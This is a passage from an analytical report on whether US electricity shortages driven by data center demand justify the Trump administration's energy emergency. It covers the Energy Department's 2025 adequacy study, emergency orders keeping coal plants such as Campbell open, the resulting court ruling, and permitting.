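All these measures depend on forecasts of electricity demand, and demand from data centers is unusually hard to predict. A developer who doesn't know which utility can supply power soonest has good reason to ask several for the same project. Xie and colleagues warn that planners who treat each request as a separate project will overstate demand.

Suppose three neighboring utilities share 10,000 megawatts of dependable capacity. Their combined peak demand will be 8,000 megawatts without new data centers, and they aim for a reserve margin of 15%. A developer plans one 600-megawatt data center and asks all three for power.

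If planners count the project once, peak demand is 8,600 megawatts. With a 15% reserve, the utilities need 8,600 × 1.15 = 9,890 megawatts of capacity, which leaves a surplus of 110. But if each utility includes the project in its own forecast and someone adds the forecasts together, the peak becomes 8,000 + 3 × 600 = 9,800 megawatts. The utilities then need 11,270 megawatts and are 1,270 short. The reserve margin falls from about 16% to 2%, even though no one has changed a plan or reported anything false.

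Planners can also underestimate demand. According to Xie and colleagues, a data center often arrives within 12 to 24 months, while new plants and power lines typically take three to seven years. A utility that ignores every project until construction starts avoids the double counting but may be unable to serve the projects that are built.

### The Energy Department's study of July 2025

The Department of Energy published its *Resource Adequacy Report* on July 7, 2025, in response to Trump's April grid order. The report is the government's main technical case that electricity is running short, and the department also meant it to guide emergency orders to power plants.

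The department's analysts simulated every hour of 2030 under the weather of 12 different years. They assumed 50 gigawatts of new demand from data centers, a middle value among published estimates of about 35 to 108, and 51 gigawatts from everything else. They also assumed that owners would close 104 gigawatts of old plants by 2030, including 71 of coal and 25 of gas, and that developers would complete 209 gigawatts of new capacity, mainly solar (124), wind (32), four-hour batteries (31) and gas (20). A second version of the simulation kept all the old plants open.

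| Result | Current system | 2030, old plants close | 2030, old plants stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outage hours per year | 8.1 | 817.7 | 269.9 |
| Outage hours in the worst weather year | 50 | 1,316 | 658 |
| Share of energy demand unmet, on average | 0.0005% | 0.0465% | 0.0164% |

The department based its warning that the risk of outages could rise a hundredfold on the increase from 8.1 to 817.7 hours. That total appears to include every hour in which any region would be short of power, even slightly, and the department was not predicting a nationwide blackout lasting more than a month. PJM, the grid that covers much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, would be short for 430 hours. Even in this scenario, the country would meet more than 99.9% of its demand. New England and New York passed the test, but the analysts had assigned them no new data centers.

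A fairly small gap can produce a very large number of hours, because data centers draw power day and night. The department calculated that about 23 gigawatts of imaginary plants that never fail, nearly all of them in PJM and Texas, would close the gap. That is less than 3% of the peak it projected for 2030. (The report is inconsistent about whether this figure assumes that the old plants close.)

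The most important qualification is in the methods chapter, where the Department of Energy explains that the unmet demand represents "unrealizable AI and data center load growth", not a level of outages that grid operators would permit. In other words, it represents data centers that the grid could not serve and that utilities would presumably refuse or delay. This makes the study better evidence that a lack of power could slow the AI build-out than that households will lose their electricity. In its public fact sheet, however, the department warned of a significant increase in outages and presented the study as confirmation of the energy emergency.

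### What the critics disputed

The main complaint was that the department applied a looser standard to plant retirements than to new plants. It counted a retirement once the owner had announced it, even if the owner had not begun the formal process. It counted a new plant only if the project was nearly certain, for example because the developer had signed a connection agreement. Few projects reach that stage years ahead, so the model includes very little new capacity after 2026.

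Three trade groups, the American Clean Power Association, Advanced Energy United and ACORE, made this argument in their *Request for Rehearing of the Clean Energy Organizations* (2025). Their members build wind farms, solar farms and batteries, and would lose revenue if the government kept old plants running. The groups also complained that the department had overlooked two closed nuclear plants of about 800 megawatts each, Palisades in Michigan and Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which their owners were restarting. GridLab, a nonprofit that advises on clean energy and the grid, reached similar conclusions. Both GridLab and the trade groups compared the department's assumptions with data from the government's own Energy Information Administration (EIA).

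| Gigawatts by 2030 | Energy Department study | EIA data, according to GridLab | EIA data, according to the trade groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants closing | 104 | 52 | – |
| All new capacity | 209 | 200 | 262 |
| New gas plants | 20 | 35 | almost 40 |
| New batteries | 31 | 53 | 66 |

The critics are most convincing on retirements and batteries. They disagree with each other on total new capacity, and by GridLab's count the department's figure was slightly high. The trade groups also pointed to nearly 2,000 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect, but Xie and colleagues note that fewer than a quarter of such projects have historically begun operating. Anyone who discounts data center developers' duplicate requests should discount these projects too. Still, if only a tenth of them succeeded, they would roughly double the new capacity the department counted.

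GridLab also noted that PJM and two neighboring grids had started programs to connect power plants faster. It expected these programs to add 43 gigawatts of gas and batteries by 2030, whereas the department had allowed for 13.5 gigawatts of such capacity in those regions. But GridLab conceded that the demand forecast, though aggressive, was "not necessarily unreasonable", since it reflected what utilities and grid operators were reporting.

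Some criticism came from people with no stake in clean energy. Kent Chandler, a former chair of Kentucky's utility regulator now at a free-market think tank, called the department's assumptions "near-extreme", according to Utility Dive. In R Street's *Clean Energy Groups Seek Rehearing on DOE Resource Adequacy Report*, he objected that the department had relied on one view of future supply, while most studies compare several and estimate the likelihood of each. He thought the result might show that the industry and its regulators were falling short, but could not justify keeping every plant open at any cost. *Resource adequacy* (Sercy and Levine, 2025) was milder, crediting the department with drawing attention to a neglected subject.

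The department's model still projects 269.9 outage hours with every old plant open, so changing its assumptions about retirements would not by itself eliminate the projected shortage. The department has no comparable defense of its assumptions about new plants, because it never tested what would happen if developers kept finishing ordinary projects after 2026.

### What other forecasters expect

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, has estimated that data centers could use between 6.7% and 12% of the country's electricity by 2028. *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) cites that range and a tally of utilities' forecasts. The growth in peak demand that utilities expected over five years rose from 38 gigawatts in 2023 to 128 gigawatts a year later.

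Forecasts from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, have risen similarly. In 2022, NERC forecast that summer peak demand would grow by 55 gigawatts over ten years. Its next three annual forecasts of ten-year growth were 80, 132 and 224 gigawatts, according to its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. Data centers account for most of the latest figure.

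A forecast that quadruples in three years probably reflects both accelerating demand and developers sending out more requests. Whatever the cause, it is a poor basis for precise claims about 2030.

NERC published the latest of these assessments in January 2026. Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* reported that 13 of the 23 areas NERC assessed faced elevated or high risk within five years. NERC expects high-risk areas to miss its reliability standard, while elevated-risk areas should meet it but could run short in extreme weather. The high-risk areas included PJM, Texas, MISO (which runs the grid in much of the Midwest) and parts of the Pacific Northwest. NERC rated PJM high-risk from 2029, according to the Washington Examiner's *Much of grid risks failure in years ahead* (2026).

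The best support for the shortage claim is the warning from NERC, which is independent of the administration. But Switchgear Magazine quoted John Moura, who directs NERC's assessments, as calling the document "not a prediction of failure but an early warning" and saying the risks would stay manageable if new plants came online on schedule.

Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), consultants working for four environmental groups, argued in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that even NERC's assessment was too pessimistic. They said NERC had undercounted likely new plants and imports from neighboring regions, and had probably overestimated demand. They accepted that some of NERC's concerns were important. Their objections resemble those against the Energy Department's study.

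### What has happened so far

Data centers' electricity use grew from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018, or 1.9% of American demand, to more than 200 in 2025, or 4.8%, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). If the share kept growing at the average rate of those seven years, it would reach about 7% in 2028, near the bottom of Lawrence Berkeley's range. To reach the top of the range, the share would have to be two and a half times its 2025 level by 2028.

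National peak demand has changed less. NERC expected a summer peak of about 865 gigawatts in 2026, up from 842 in 2023, according to Utility Dive. That is growth of less than 1% a year, compared with more than 2% in the long-term forecast. Peaks depend heavily on the weather, so three years of figures are weak evidence, but most of the predicted surge has not happened yet.

Late projects are part of the reason. The law firm Foley & Lardner noted that several areas had lowered their forecasts for 2026 because large customers were connecting more slowly than they had requested. The combined peak forecast still rose by more than 11 gigawatts. A late data center still needs power when it opens, so delays only postpone the need for new supply. A cancellation would remove that need, but planners cannot easily tell a canceled project from a late one until the developer publicly gives up.

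The clearest sign of scarcity is the price of capacity in PJM, the grid operator that serves 13 states and the District of Columbia, including northern Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centers. PJM holds auctions to pay power plant owners for promising to have their plants available in a future year. Golden and colleagues cite an increase in the price from $30 to $270 per megawatt per day between 2023 and 2024. For a plant with 1,000 megawatts of accepted capacity, that would raise the yearly payment from about $11 million to $99 million.

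These prices partly reflect data centers that do not exist yet. Crosier and colleagues reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributed 40% of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centers due to open in 2027 and 2028. If some of them never open, customers will have paid for forecast demand that never materialized.

High prices should attract new power plants, and the three clean energy trade groups criticized the Energy Department for ignoring this. PJM's July 2026 auction, however, attracted only about 525 megawatts of new resources for the year beginning in mid-2028, while its forecast of demand for that year rose by about 2,000 megawatts. Crosier and colleagues explain that investors might hold back because plants are expensive and slow to build, nobody knows how many data centers will appear, and each new plant lowers the price earned by the owner's other plants. An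 investor can therefore do better by stopping construction while demand is still growing.

Elsewhere, supply grew quickly. In its *Summer 2026 Assessment* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, projected 75 gigawatts of net new summer capacity and adequate supply in every area under normal conditions. NERC, which counts differently, found 58 gigawatts of new summer capacity and cut the number of areas it considered at risk from six to four. The Institute for Energy Research, which favors fossil fuels, cited a FERC estimate that power plant retirements would fall by more than half, to eight gigawatts. The Energy Department had assumed retirements of about 17 gigawatts a year.

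These figures do not settle the argument over the study. The department had also expected large additions in 2026, and its doubtful assumption is about the years after that. Some owners may have kept their plants open because of the administration's policies, so the low number of retirements does not by itself show that the department's prediction was wrong. NRECA, the association of rural electric cooperatives, reported that Moura warned against reading the better summer outlook as a decline in overall risk.

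The outlook for winter 2026–27 is similarly mixed. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) quoted NERC's president as saying that the supply outlook had improved, though demand was rising in 21 of the 23 areas. *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (The Times Leader, 2026) reported that FERC also found more generation than a year earlier, but thought that data center demand left a smaller margin for error.

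Kearney and McLaughlin reported in *U.S. faces growing risks of power outages due to rising winter demand* that a storm in January 2026 cut power to more than a million homes and businesses. But storms bring down power lines as well as straining power plants, so the number of customers who lost power does not measure a shortage of generation.

Golden and colleagues looked for more localized effects by comparing areas near data centers with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large AI models. They estimated that the areas near data centers had an extra half to one outage per year. Release dates only roughly indicate when a data center is busy, and a local problem like this would call more for better equipment nearby than for new power plants.

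### Whether it is an emergency

Data center demand is growing fast, and several regions have a supply problem that could become serious before 2030. PJM is the clearest case, based on assessments by the Energy Department and NERC and on auction prices. The evidence for a national emergency in January 2025 is much weaker. In the department's own model of the current system, every region except Texas met the standard of 2.4 outage hours a year, and Texas exceeded it by only 1.4 hours.

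The best argument for the administration is that if data centers open within two years and power plants take five, officials who wait until a shortage is certain will not have time to build. The administration's lawyers have told a court that an emergency need not be imminent to justify keeping coal plants open, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*.

That argument is a good reason to start building early but a weaker reason to use emergency powers, because states, utilities and grid operators already plan five years ahead, with public hearings and attention to cost. The trade groups calculated that keeping one plant open from August 2025 until 2030 would take 18 consecutive 90-day emergency orders. In New York, the ordinary planning process has seven years to respond to a forecast shortage. The state's grid operator expects to be about 225 megawatts short in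 2033 and 1,850 short by 2036, according to Walton (2026) in *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*.

By comparison, PJM faced something much closer to an emergency in May 2026. Hot weather arrived while some plants were offline for seasonal repairs, and PJM asked all generators to stay available. The Energy Department then granted PJM's request for an order moving data centers onto their own backup generators for May 18 to 20, according to headlines collected by PA Environment Daily (2026). The danger was limited to one region and a few days, and the remedy worked within hours. The episode shows that a region can come under strain outside the summer and winter peaks, even in a year when its annual outlook is good.

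### The sources the emergency leaves out

If the country urgently lacks electricity, an emergency program should favor whatever can supply it soonest. But the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14156* (2025) leaves wind, solar and batteries out of its definition of "energy." The order then defines generation as the use of "energy" to produce electricity, so producing electricity from wind does not count as generation. Agencies can still approve wind and solar projects under ordinary law, but the order's instruction to look for emergency powers applies to other sources.

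The omitted sources are among the quickest to build. Crosier and colleagues describe renewable projects as the fastest way to add capacity, although permits, politics and local opposition can delay them for years. Buyers of new gas turbines wait five to seven years, so a company that ordered one on the day of the declaration would receive it in 2030 at the earliest.

The administration replies that the grid needs supply that operators can turn on when needed. Trump complained in the order of an "intermittent" supply, and the Energy Department blamed the risk of outages partly on too much reliance on such sources. The objection has substance, because solar panels produce nothing on a freezing, windless night, when people most need heat. A four-hour battery helps through an evening but cannot supply a region through several days of bad weather. The Institute for Energy Research adds that batteries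 only store what other plants have generated. NERC, which has no stake in the order, also warns that replacing coal with solar power and batteries raises the risk of shortfalls, especially in winter.

But this is a reason to count wind and solar power at less than their full capacity, which planners already do. GridBeyond's *US to have adequate resources to meet normal summer peak demand* reported that NERC counted 30.5 gigawatts of new solar capacity as 16.4 gigawatts at the summer peak. More than 16 gigawatts of new batteries could move some of that power into the evening. NERC lowered its summer risk rating for Texas, MISO and the central plains between 2025 and 2026. The Senate Energy Committee's *Solar Energy and Storage Reduces Risk of Outages* attributes the improvement to solar power and batteries.

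Plants that run on demand also fail, often in the same cold weather. NERC warned that limits on gas pipelines and power lines could cause shortages in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England in the winter of 2026–27 (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). The Energy Department acknowledged that the outage records used in its 2025 study leave out failures caused by interrupted fuel supplies. Its model may therefore overstate how reliable gas plants are.

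Keeping old coal and gas plants open is faster than building anything, so on this point the administration's preference for fossil fuels fits its claim of urgency. But in the department's own simulation, outage hours would still rise more than thirtyfold with every plant open, so the country would also need new capacity. In the study, about nine tenths of the new capacity expected by 2030 is solar, wind or batteries, so any policy that slows those projects makes the forecast shortage worse. Less than a month after the study came out, the Interior Department cited it in an order telling officials to consider how much capacity an energy project provides for the space it takes up. The trade groups expected that test to count against wind and solar farms.

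## Emergency powers over power plants and energy supply

Starting in May 2025, the Department of Energy used emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to keep old coal plants open. Section 202(c) has its own test for an emergency, so the orders had little legal connection to Trump's energy emergency, though many people saw them as part of it. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the first order failed the section 202(c) test.

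### How a national emergency begins and ends

When Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, emergencies that presidents had declared in 1933 and 1950 were still in force. Congress wanted such declarations to be public and temporary. The act did not define an emergency or give the president new powers.

The president signs an emergency declaration, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register. He must also name the statutes he means to use, either in the declaration or in a later order. He can use more than a hundred provisions in other laws this way, each with its own conditions. For example, the military construction authority that Trump activated in Order 14156 lets the Defense Department start projects that Congress has not authorized, but only if the emergency requires the use of the armed forces and the projects support them. A power line for civilian customers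 would be hard to justify under those conditions.

A president who wants to extend an emergency past its anniversary must notify Congress in the 90 days before that date. Trump did so for the energy emergency in January 2026, and he can renew it again without showing that anything has got worse. The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

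Congress can end an emergency early by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The National Emergencies Act originally let the two houses do this without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, and Congress changed the act two years later. Few presidents will sign a resolution ending their own emergency, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

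They can at least force a vote, because the act gives these resolutions a fast route to the floor. Democratic senators Tim Kaine and Martin Heinrich did so on February 26, 2025, and the Senate voted 52 to 47 against their resolution to end the energy emergency.

### A separate test for power plants

Congress wrote section 202(c) in 1935, and the Energy Department has held the power since 1977. The secretary can use it in wartime, or after determining that "an emergency exists" because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, power plants, power lines, or fuel or water for the plants, or "other causes". The secretary can then order temporary connections to the grid or require a plant to generate, without holding a hearing first.

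None of this depends on the president's declaration, so the department could still have issued all the orders described below if the Senate resolution had become law. The declaration also cannot justify a weak order, because judges look at the shortage the secretary identified.

An order to run an old plant may force the owner to break pollution limits. Under a law Congress passed in 2015, an owner who must break an environmental rule to comply is not liable and neighbors cannot sue over it, but the order can last no more than 90 days. The department can renew it, but must try to limit the pollution. These orders are supposed to make the grid safer, but they shift some of the risk to people who live near the plant.

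Before 2025 the department mostly used the power for storms, heat waves and blackouts, usually because a utility or grid operator had asked. Klass and Owen (2026) argue in *The President and the Power Grid* that Trump broke sharply with that practice by directing the department to use powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring aging coal plants. They say this increased the president's role at the expense of FERC, the expert agency Congress had put in charge of power markets and grid reliability.

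These orders had some precedent. From 2017, the department repeatedly renewed an order for two old coal units at Yorktown, Virginia, while a utility finished a new power line. But PJM, the area's grid operator, had asked for that order, and it was clear that the new line would end the need for it.

### The Campbell plant

The J.H. Campbell plant, near Lake Michigan west of Grand Rapids, can generate roughly 1,400 megawatts, and its oldest unit dates from the early 1960s. Its owner, Consumers Energy, spent several years planning to close it on May 31, 2025, and replace it with a mix of new and expanded sources. According to Inside Climate News, the closure was part of a plan to save customers $600 million through 2040.

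The Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, and MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, reviewed the plan. According to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), both approved it after finding that the replacements would meet reliability standards and more than make up for the lost generation, with cheaper and cleaner power. If MISO had found that it still needed the plant, its ordinary rules would have allowed it to pay Consumers Energy to delay the closure.

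On May 23, 2025, eight days before the closing date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered MISO and Consumers Energy to keep the plant available. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) repeats his finding that an emergency existed in parts of the Midwest because of a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities "and other causes". Wright relied partly on NERC's summer outlook, which put MISO at elevated risk of running short in extreme conditions. He also cited MISO's latest capacity auction, although that auction had secured more capacity than MISO's own standard required.

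A risk of shortage in extreme weather would normally end with the summer. Wright renewed the order on August 20, 2025, and the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) shows that his finding was almost the same as before. He renewed it again in November 2025 and in February, May, August and November 2026.

Each renewal is a new order, so opponents had to object to each one separately. Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel asked the department to reconsider both the fourth and fifth orders. The Public Interest Organizations, a coalition of environmental and community groups, complained that the fourth order largely "parrots" the first three, even though they had already told the department that it was misreading its sources.

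The Department of Energy defended the policy in stronger terms over time. Its announcement of the seventh order, *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), quoted Wright as saying that keeping plants like Campbell available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives". The department said that the original emergency conditions persisted, citing a joint FERC and NERC report on the cold weather of early 2026, including Winter Storm Fern, as evidence of the need for plants that operators can turn on when they choose. It also objected that Campbell would have closed 15 years before the end of its design life.

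### How far data centers figured in the reasons

Neither the first two emergency findings nor the announcement of the seventh order mentions data centers. This is a little surprising, since a "sudden increase" in demand is the first emergency Congress listed in the section, and it fits data centers better than a shortage or "other causes." Wright instead based his findings on a lack of supply.

Trump and the Energy Department both cited data center growth in related policy documents, Trump in his April 2025 grid order and the department in its July 2025 reliability study. But the study's reliability warning was about 2030, and its model showed no such problem in the Midwest's existing system.

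The orders also do nothing specific for AI, since MISO decides when Campbell runs and the power goes to the whole grid. Keeping a plant open may let data centers connect sooner, but Wright did not have to show that any would. The Campbell orders are therefore better evidence of a policy to keep coal plants than of a policy to power AI, even though the administration used the growth of AI to argue for both.

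### What the plant cost and whether it helped

Consumers Energy says it has spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order*). That is about $555,000 a day over the roughly 540 days between the first order and the seventh, close to environmental groups' estimate that it costs families in the Midwest more than $600,000 a day.

At the court hearing in May 2026, a lawyer for Consumers Energy gave a much lower net cost of $43 million so far, Canary Media reported. A month later, Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026) put the cost at more than $248 million, based on the company's financial filings. A net figure normally subtracts what a plant earns by selling its electricity, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Earthjustice represented opponents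 of the orders, so it had a reason to choose the larger number.

Customers are likely to pay most of the bill. Consumers Energy joined the lawsuit to ask the judges not to undermine its right to recover its costs from them. The company had wanted to close the plant to save its customers money, but it had little reason to fight the order once it could pass on the costs.

The benefits to customers are harder to determine. In *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?*, Howland (2026) found that some units under emergency orders had run when electricity supply was tight and may have helped keep the grid reliable. Environmental groups replied that there is no evidence that the Campbell plant ever prevented an outage.

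Both statements can be true. A plant that runs during a storm shows that the grid operator found it useful, perhaps because it was cheaper than another plant at that hour. To show that the plant prevented a blackout, the department would have to show that MISO would otherwise have run out of reserves. This analysis is possible because grid operators record which plants were available each hour, and it would be the best evidence for or against the policy.

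### Michigan v. Department of Energy

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court heard the case in May 2026. On September 11 it ruled 3–0 against the department, the first time a court had ruled against one of these coal orders, according to Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026), in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*.

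The two sides disagreed about what counts as an emergency under the section. The challengers said that the secretary could act only when a shortage was imminent and nobody had another remedy. The department thought that a long-term shortage of power plants was enough, even if no blackout was imminent.

The statute's text gave the department some support. As Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* pointed out, the secretary has the authority "whenever" he determines that an emergency exists, and Congress included a shortage of generating facilities among its possible causes. Building a power plant takes years, so a shortage of plants is rarely sudden. Under the department's long-standing regulations, an emergency can also result from poor planning or a failure to build. But those regulations also require whoever is short of power to make firm arrangements, so that nobody needs "a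 continuing emergency order".

Judge Cornelia Pillard, who wrote the opinion, began with the ordinary meaning of "emergency". She reasoned that the word limits the secretary's emergency powers to an identified risk of a substantial shortfall that calls for immediate action. On this reading, a shortage of power plants can cause an emergency but is not one by itself.

Pillard then looked at the provisions around section 202(c). Under section 202(a), utilities can coordinate voluntarily through regional bodies such as MISO to secure enough power. Section 202(b) lets FERC order one company to connect to another or sell it electricity, but only if a state or utility asks. Section 202(c) comes last and lets the department act without being asked. Pillard inferred that Congress had meant it as a last resort. If the secretary could use it for ordinary shortages, he would have little need to wait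 for the request that section 202(b) requires.

Her other main argument concerned the states' authority over power plants. For almost a century, states have decided which plants companies may build and when they may close them, while the federal government has regulated wholesale power sales and interstate transmission. Under the department's reading, she wrote, the secretary could "pick its preferred power sources" in any state and order them to run without the reviews and hearings that state planners must hold. Congress is much more likely to have made a narrow exception to the states' role than to have given the department a general power to overrule them.

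The court held that the secretary must identify a "risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply that calls for immediate action". It also held that the department itself must need to act because states, utilities and grid operators cannot or will not respond. Wright's order failed because the circumstances he described did not justify it. Pillard did not have to decide whether the Midwest would be short of power in 2030. In *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, Howland (2026) quoted her warning that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" and threatens the stability of the energy market.

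The opinion leaves a difficulty because a demolished plant cannot be restarted when a shortage arrives. An official who expects a shortage in three years may therefore have to act on the day the plant closes. The department could argue that this made the need for action immediate, but at Campbell the state and the grid operator had examined the closure and approved it. The argument would be stronger for a plant whose closure a grid operator opposed, and the opinion seems to leave room for an order in such a case.

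The ruling also lets the department keep using its emergency authority as it traditionally has. In May 2026, PJM asked for an order moving data centers onto their backup generators for three hot days. An order like that should pass the test because the danger was imminent and the grid operator had said it needed help.

### The seventh order and the request for a rehearing

In October 2026 the department asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026) quotes its argument that the law does not require it to "subordinate, delay, or defer to the actions (or inaction) of states or utilities". States are on both sides of the case, which concerns states' rights. A coalition led by West Virginia, a major coal producer, supported the department's request. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order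 Ruling* reports the coalition's argument that the judges had limited the department "at a hard moment for the grid".

On November 13, Wright issued the seventh order, which runs from November 15, 2026, to February 12, 2027. *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) described the order as defiance of the court. *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (Planet Detroit, 2026) was more cautious, noting that the court had struck down the original order.

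The department may not have disobeyed a direct command. The first order had expired in August 2025, more than a year before the ruling, and the judges had not reviewed the seventh. A federal appeals court's decision also normally takes formal effect only after the court has dealt with any request for rehearing. But the department gave much the same reasons as before, and the only appeals court to examine its reading of the law had unanimously rejected it.

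Judicial review is weak against 90-day orders because an order can expire before a court rules on it. The court took more than a year to decide the first Campbell case, and by then Wright had issued his sixth order. Opponents can ask judges to suspend an order while a case continues, but they must show that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm.

As of mid-November, the court had not said whether it would rehear the case, and environmental groups were considering their next step. Full-court rehearings are rare. The losing side could then go to the Supreme Court. The result there would be hard to predict because the conservative majority has often been sympathetic to Trump but has also been skeptical of agencies that claim broad new powers under old laws.

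### The other plants

Campbell was the first of at least seven plants that the department kept open in this way.

| Plant | State | Fuel | First order |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell | Michigan | Coal | May 2025 |
| Eddystone | Pennsylvania | Oil and gas | May 2025 |
| Centralia | Washington | Coal | December 2025 |
| R.M. Schahfer | Indiana | Coal | December 2025 |
| F.B. Culley | Indiana | Coal | December 2025 |
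| Craig | Colorado | Coal | December 2025 |
| Stanton | Florida | Coal | By early June 2026 |

Some of these orders are harder to defend than the one for Campbell. Washington State had passed a law to end coal burning at Centralia by the end of 2025, so Wright was overriding a legislature as well as a utility's plan. The unit he kept open at Craig had broken down less than two weeks earlier, and its owners had to repair it before it could supply power. The order for Eddystone is easier to defend because PJM, the grid operator there, supported keeping the plant open.

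The Campbell ruling does not cancel the other orders. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) noted in June that the coal orders had prompted petitions for review in the same court, which will presumably apply the Campbell test if the ruling survives. But the facts differ, and the department could still try to show that a particular region faced an immediate danger.

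Use of the emergency power seems to have become routine, judging by the order numbers. The third Campbell order, in November 2025, was number 9 of that year, and the seventh was number 51 of 2026. Both counts include renewals and short orders for storms, so they are not counts of separate plants.

The department says the administration saved more than 17 gigawatts of coal capacity from closing in 2025. The coal units under emergency orders that year totaled only about 3.5 gigawatts. Owners must have postponed most of the other closures for different reasons, such as higher power prices, looser pollution rules or rising demand. The orders may have discouraged some owners from trying to close a plant, but on these numbers they were a small part of the reason coal capacity stayed open.

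### The Defense Production Act

The national emergency was more useful to Trump under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 303 lets the president support production of goods needed for national defense, for example by buying them or by promising future purchases so that a company will risk building a factory. In April 2026 Trump made determinations under the act to expand energy supply.

Ordinarily, a president must find that the goods are essential to national defense, that industry will not supply them in time without help, and that federal support is the most practical remedy. The president must also notify Congress and get its approval to spend more than $50 million on any one shortfall. Congress allowed presidents to waive these requirements during a national emergency, and Trump used the energy emergency to do so.

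Unlike at Campbell, the declaration had a direct legal effect here, removing a spending limit and a chance for Congress to object. A president can also waive these rules without an emergency by finding that a shortfall in specific goods would severely impair national defense. Because an emergency was already in force, Trump did not need to make that finding.

A determination makes spending lawful, but the money must come from funds Congress has appropriated, and a coal plant or transformer factory does not benefit until an agency signs a contract. Two months after the April determinations, the administration announced that it would spend nearly $700 million on coal-fired plants and coal exports, Daly reported. Daly did not link that plan to the determinations, and the announcement does not show that any money has been paid.

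### The emergency over foreign grid equipment

In August 2026 Trump declared a separate emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid. He had declared a similar one in May 2020, using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict purchases of grid equipment from foreign adversaries. President Biden suspended that order on taking office in January 2021 and let the emergency lapse.

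It is reasonable to worry that a hostile government could damage the grid through equipment it helped to supply. Modern batteries and solar farms connect to the grid through inverters, devices that convert their current into the form the grid uses, and manufacturers can often update inverters remotely. In 2025 American specialists reported finding undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. Someone who could switch off many of these at once might cause a blackout, so this measure is more directly related to grid safety than keeping an old coal plant open.

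Yet it could also slow the building of batteries. Chinese companies make most of the world's battery cells for grid storage, and American factories cannot quickly replace them. Even before any ban takes effect, a developer who fears that the government will forbid a component may wait to order it, and a bank may refuse to lend until the rules are clear.

The length of the delay will depend on what the rule covers. A rule covering only control systems and remote connections would address most of the danger and still let developers buy Chinese cells, which cannot receive commands by themselves. A ban on all Chinese battery equipment would be easier to enforce but would delay many more projects. Because batteries are among the quickest power sources to build, it would also worsen the shortage that Trump gave as the reason for his first energy emergency.

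## Faster permits for data centers and their power supply

An emergency order can keep an old power plant open, but a developer still needs permits to build a new data center or a new plant to supply one. States, counties and cities issue most of these permits. When Trump told agencies in July 2025 to approve data centers faster, he could speed up only the federal part of the process, which is small or nonexistent for many projects.

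### Who issues the permits

A data center uses a great deal of electricity but occupies a single site, so it usually falls under state and local control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Federal law can still apply. Sometimes a federal agency must approve part of the project, but more often a state agency issues a permit that a federal statute requires.

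| What the developer wants to do | Who usually decides |
|---|---|
| Use the land and put up buildings | City or county |
| Run gas turbines or diesel backup generators | State or local air agency, under the Clean Air Act |
| Build a gas, solar or wind plant on private land | State |
| Build or restart a nuclear plant | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Lay a gas pipeline within one state | State |
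| Lay a gas pipeline across state lines | FERC |
| Discharge wastewater into a river | State, under the Clean Water Act |
| Fill a protected wetland or stream | Army Corps of Engineers, under the Clean Water Act |
| Build on federal land | The agency that manages the land |

Many projects do not need several of the permits in this table. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* explains that most data centers send their wastewater to a public treatment works, so they do not need their own permit to discharge into a river.

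There seems to be no national count of data centers that need a federal permit. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) reported in *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* that the "vast majority" are on private land, where developers need approval from state and local authorities. Virginia, the state with the most data centers, offers a partial measure. In November 2025 its regulator listed 184 air permits for more than 660 data centers, most of them for backup generators, according to the Congressional Research Service. The ratio of permits to data centers will probably rise because more developers now plan to run their own gas plants.

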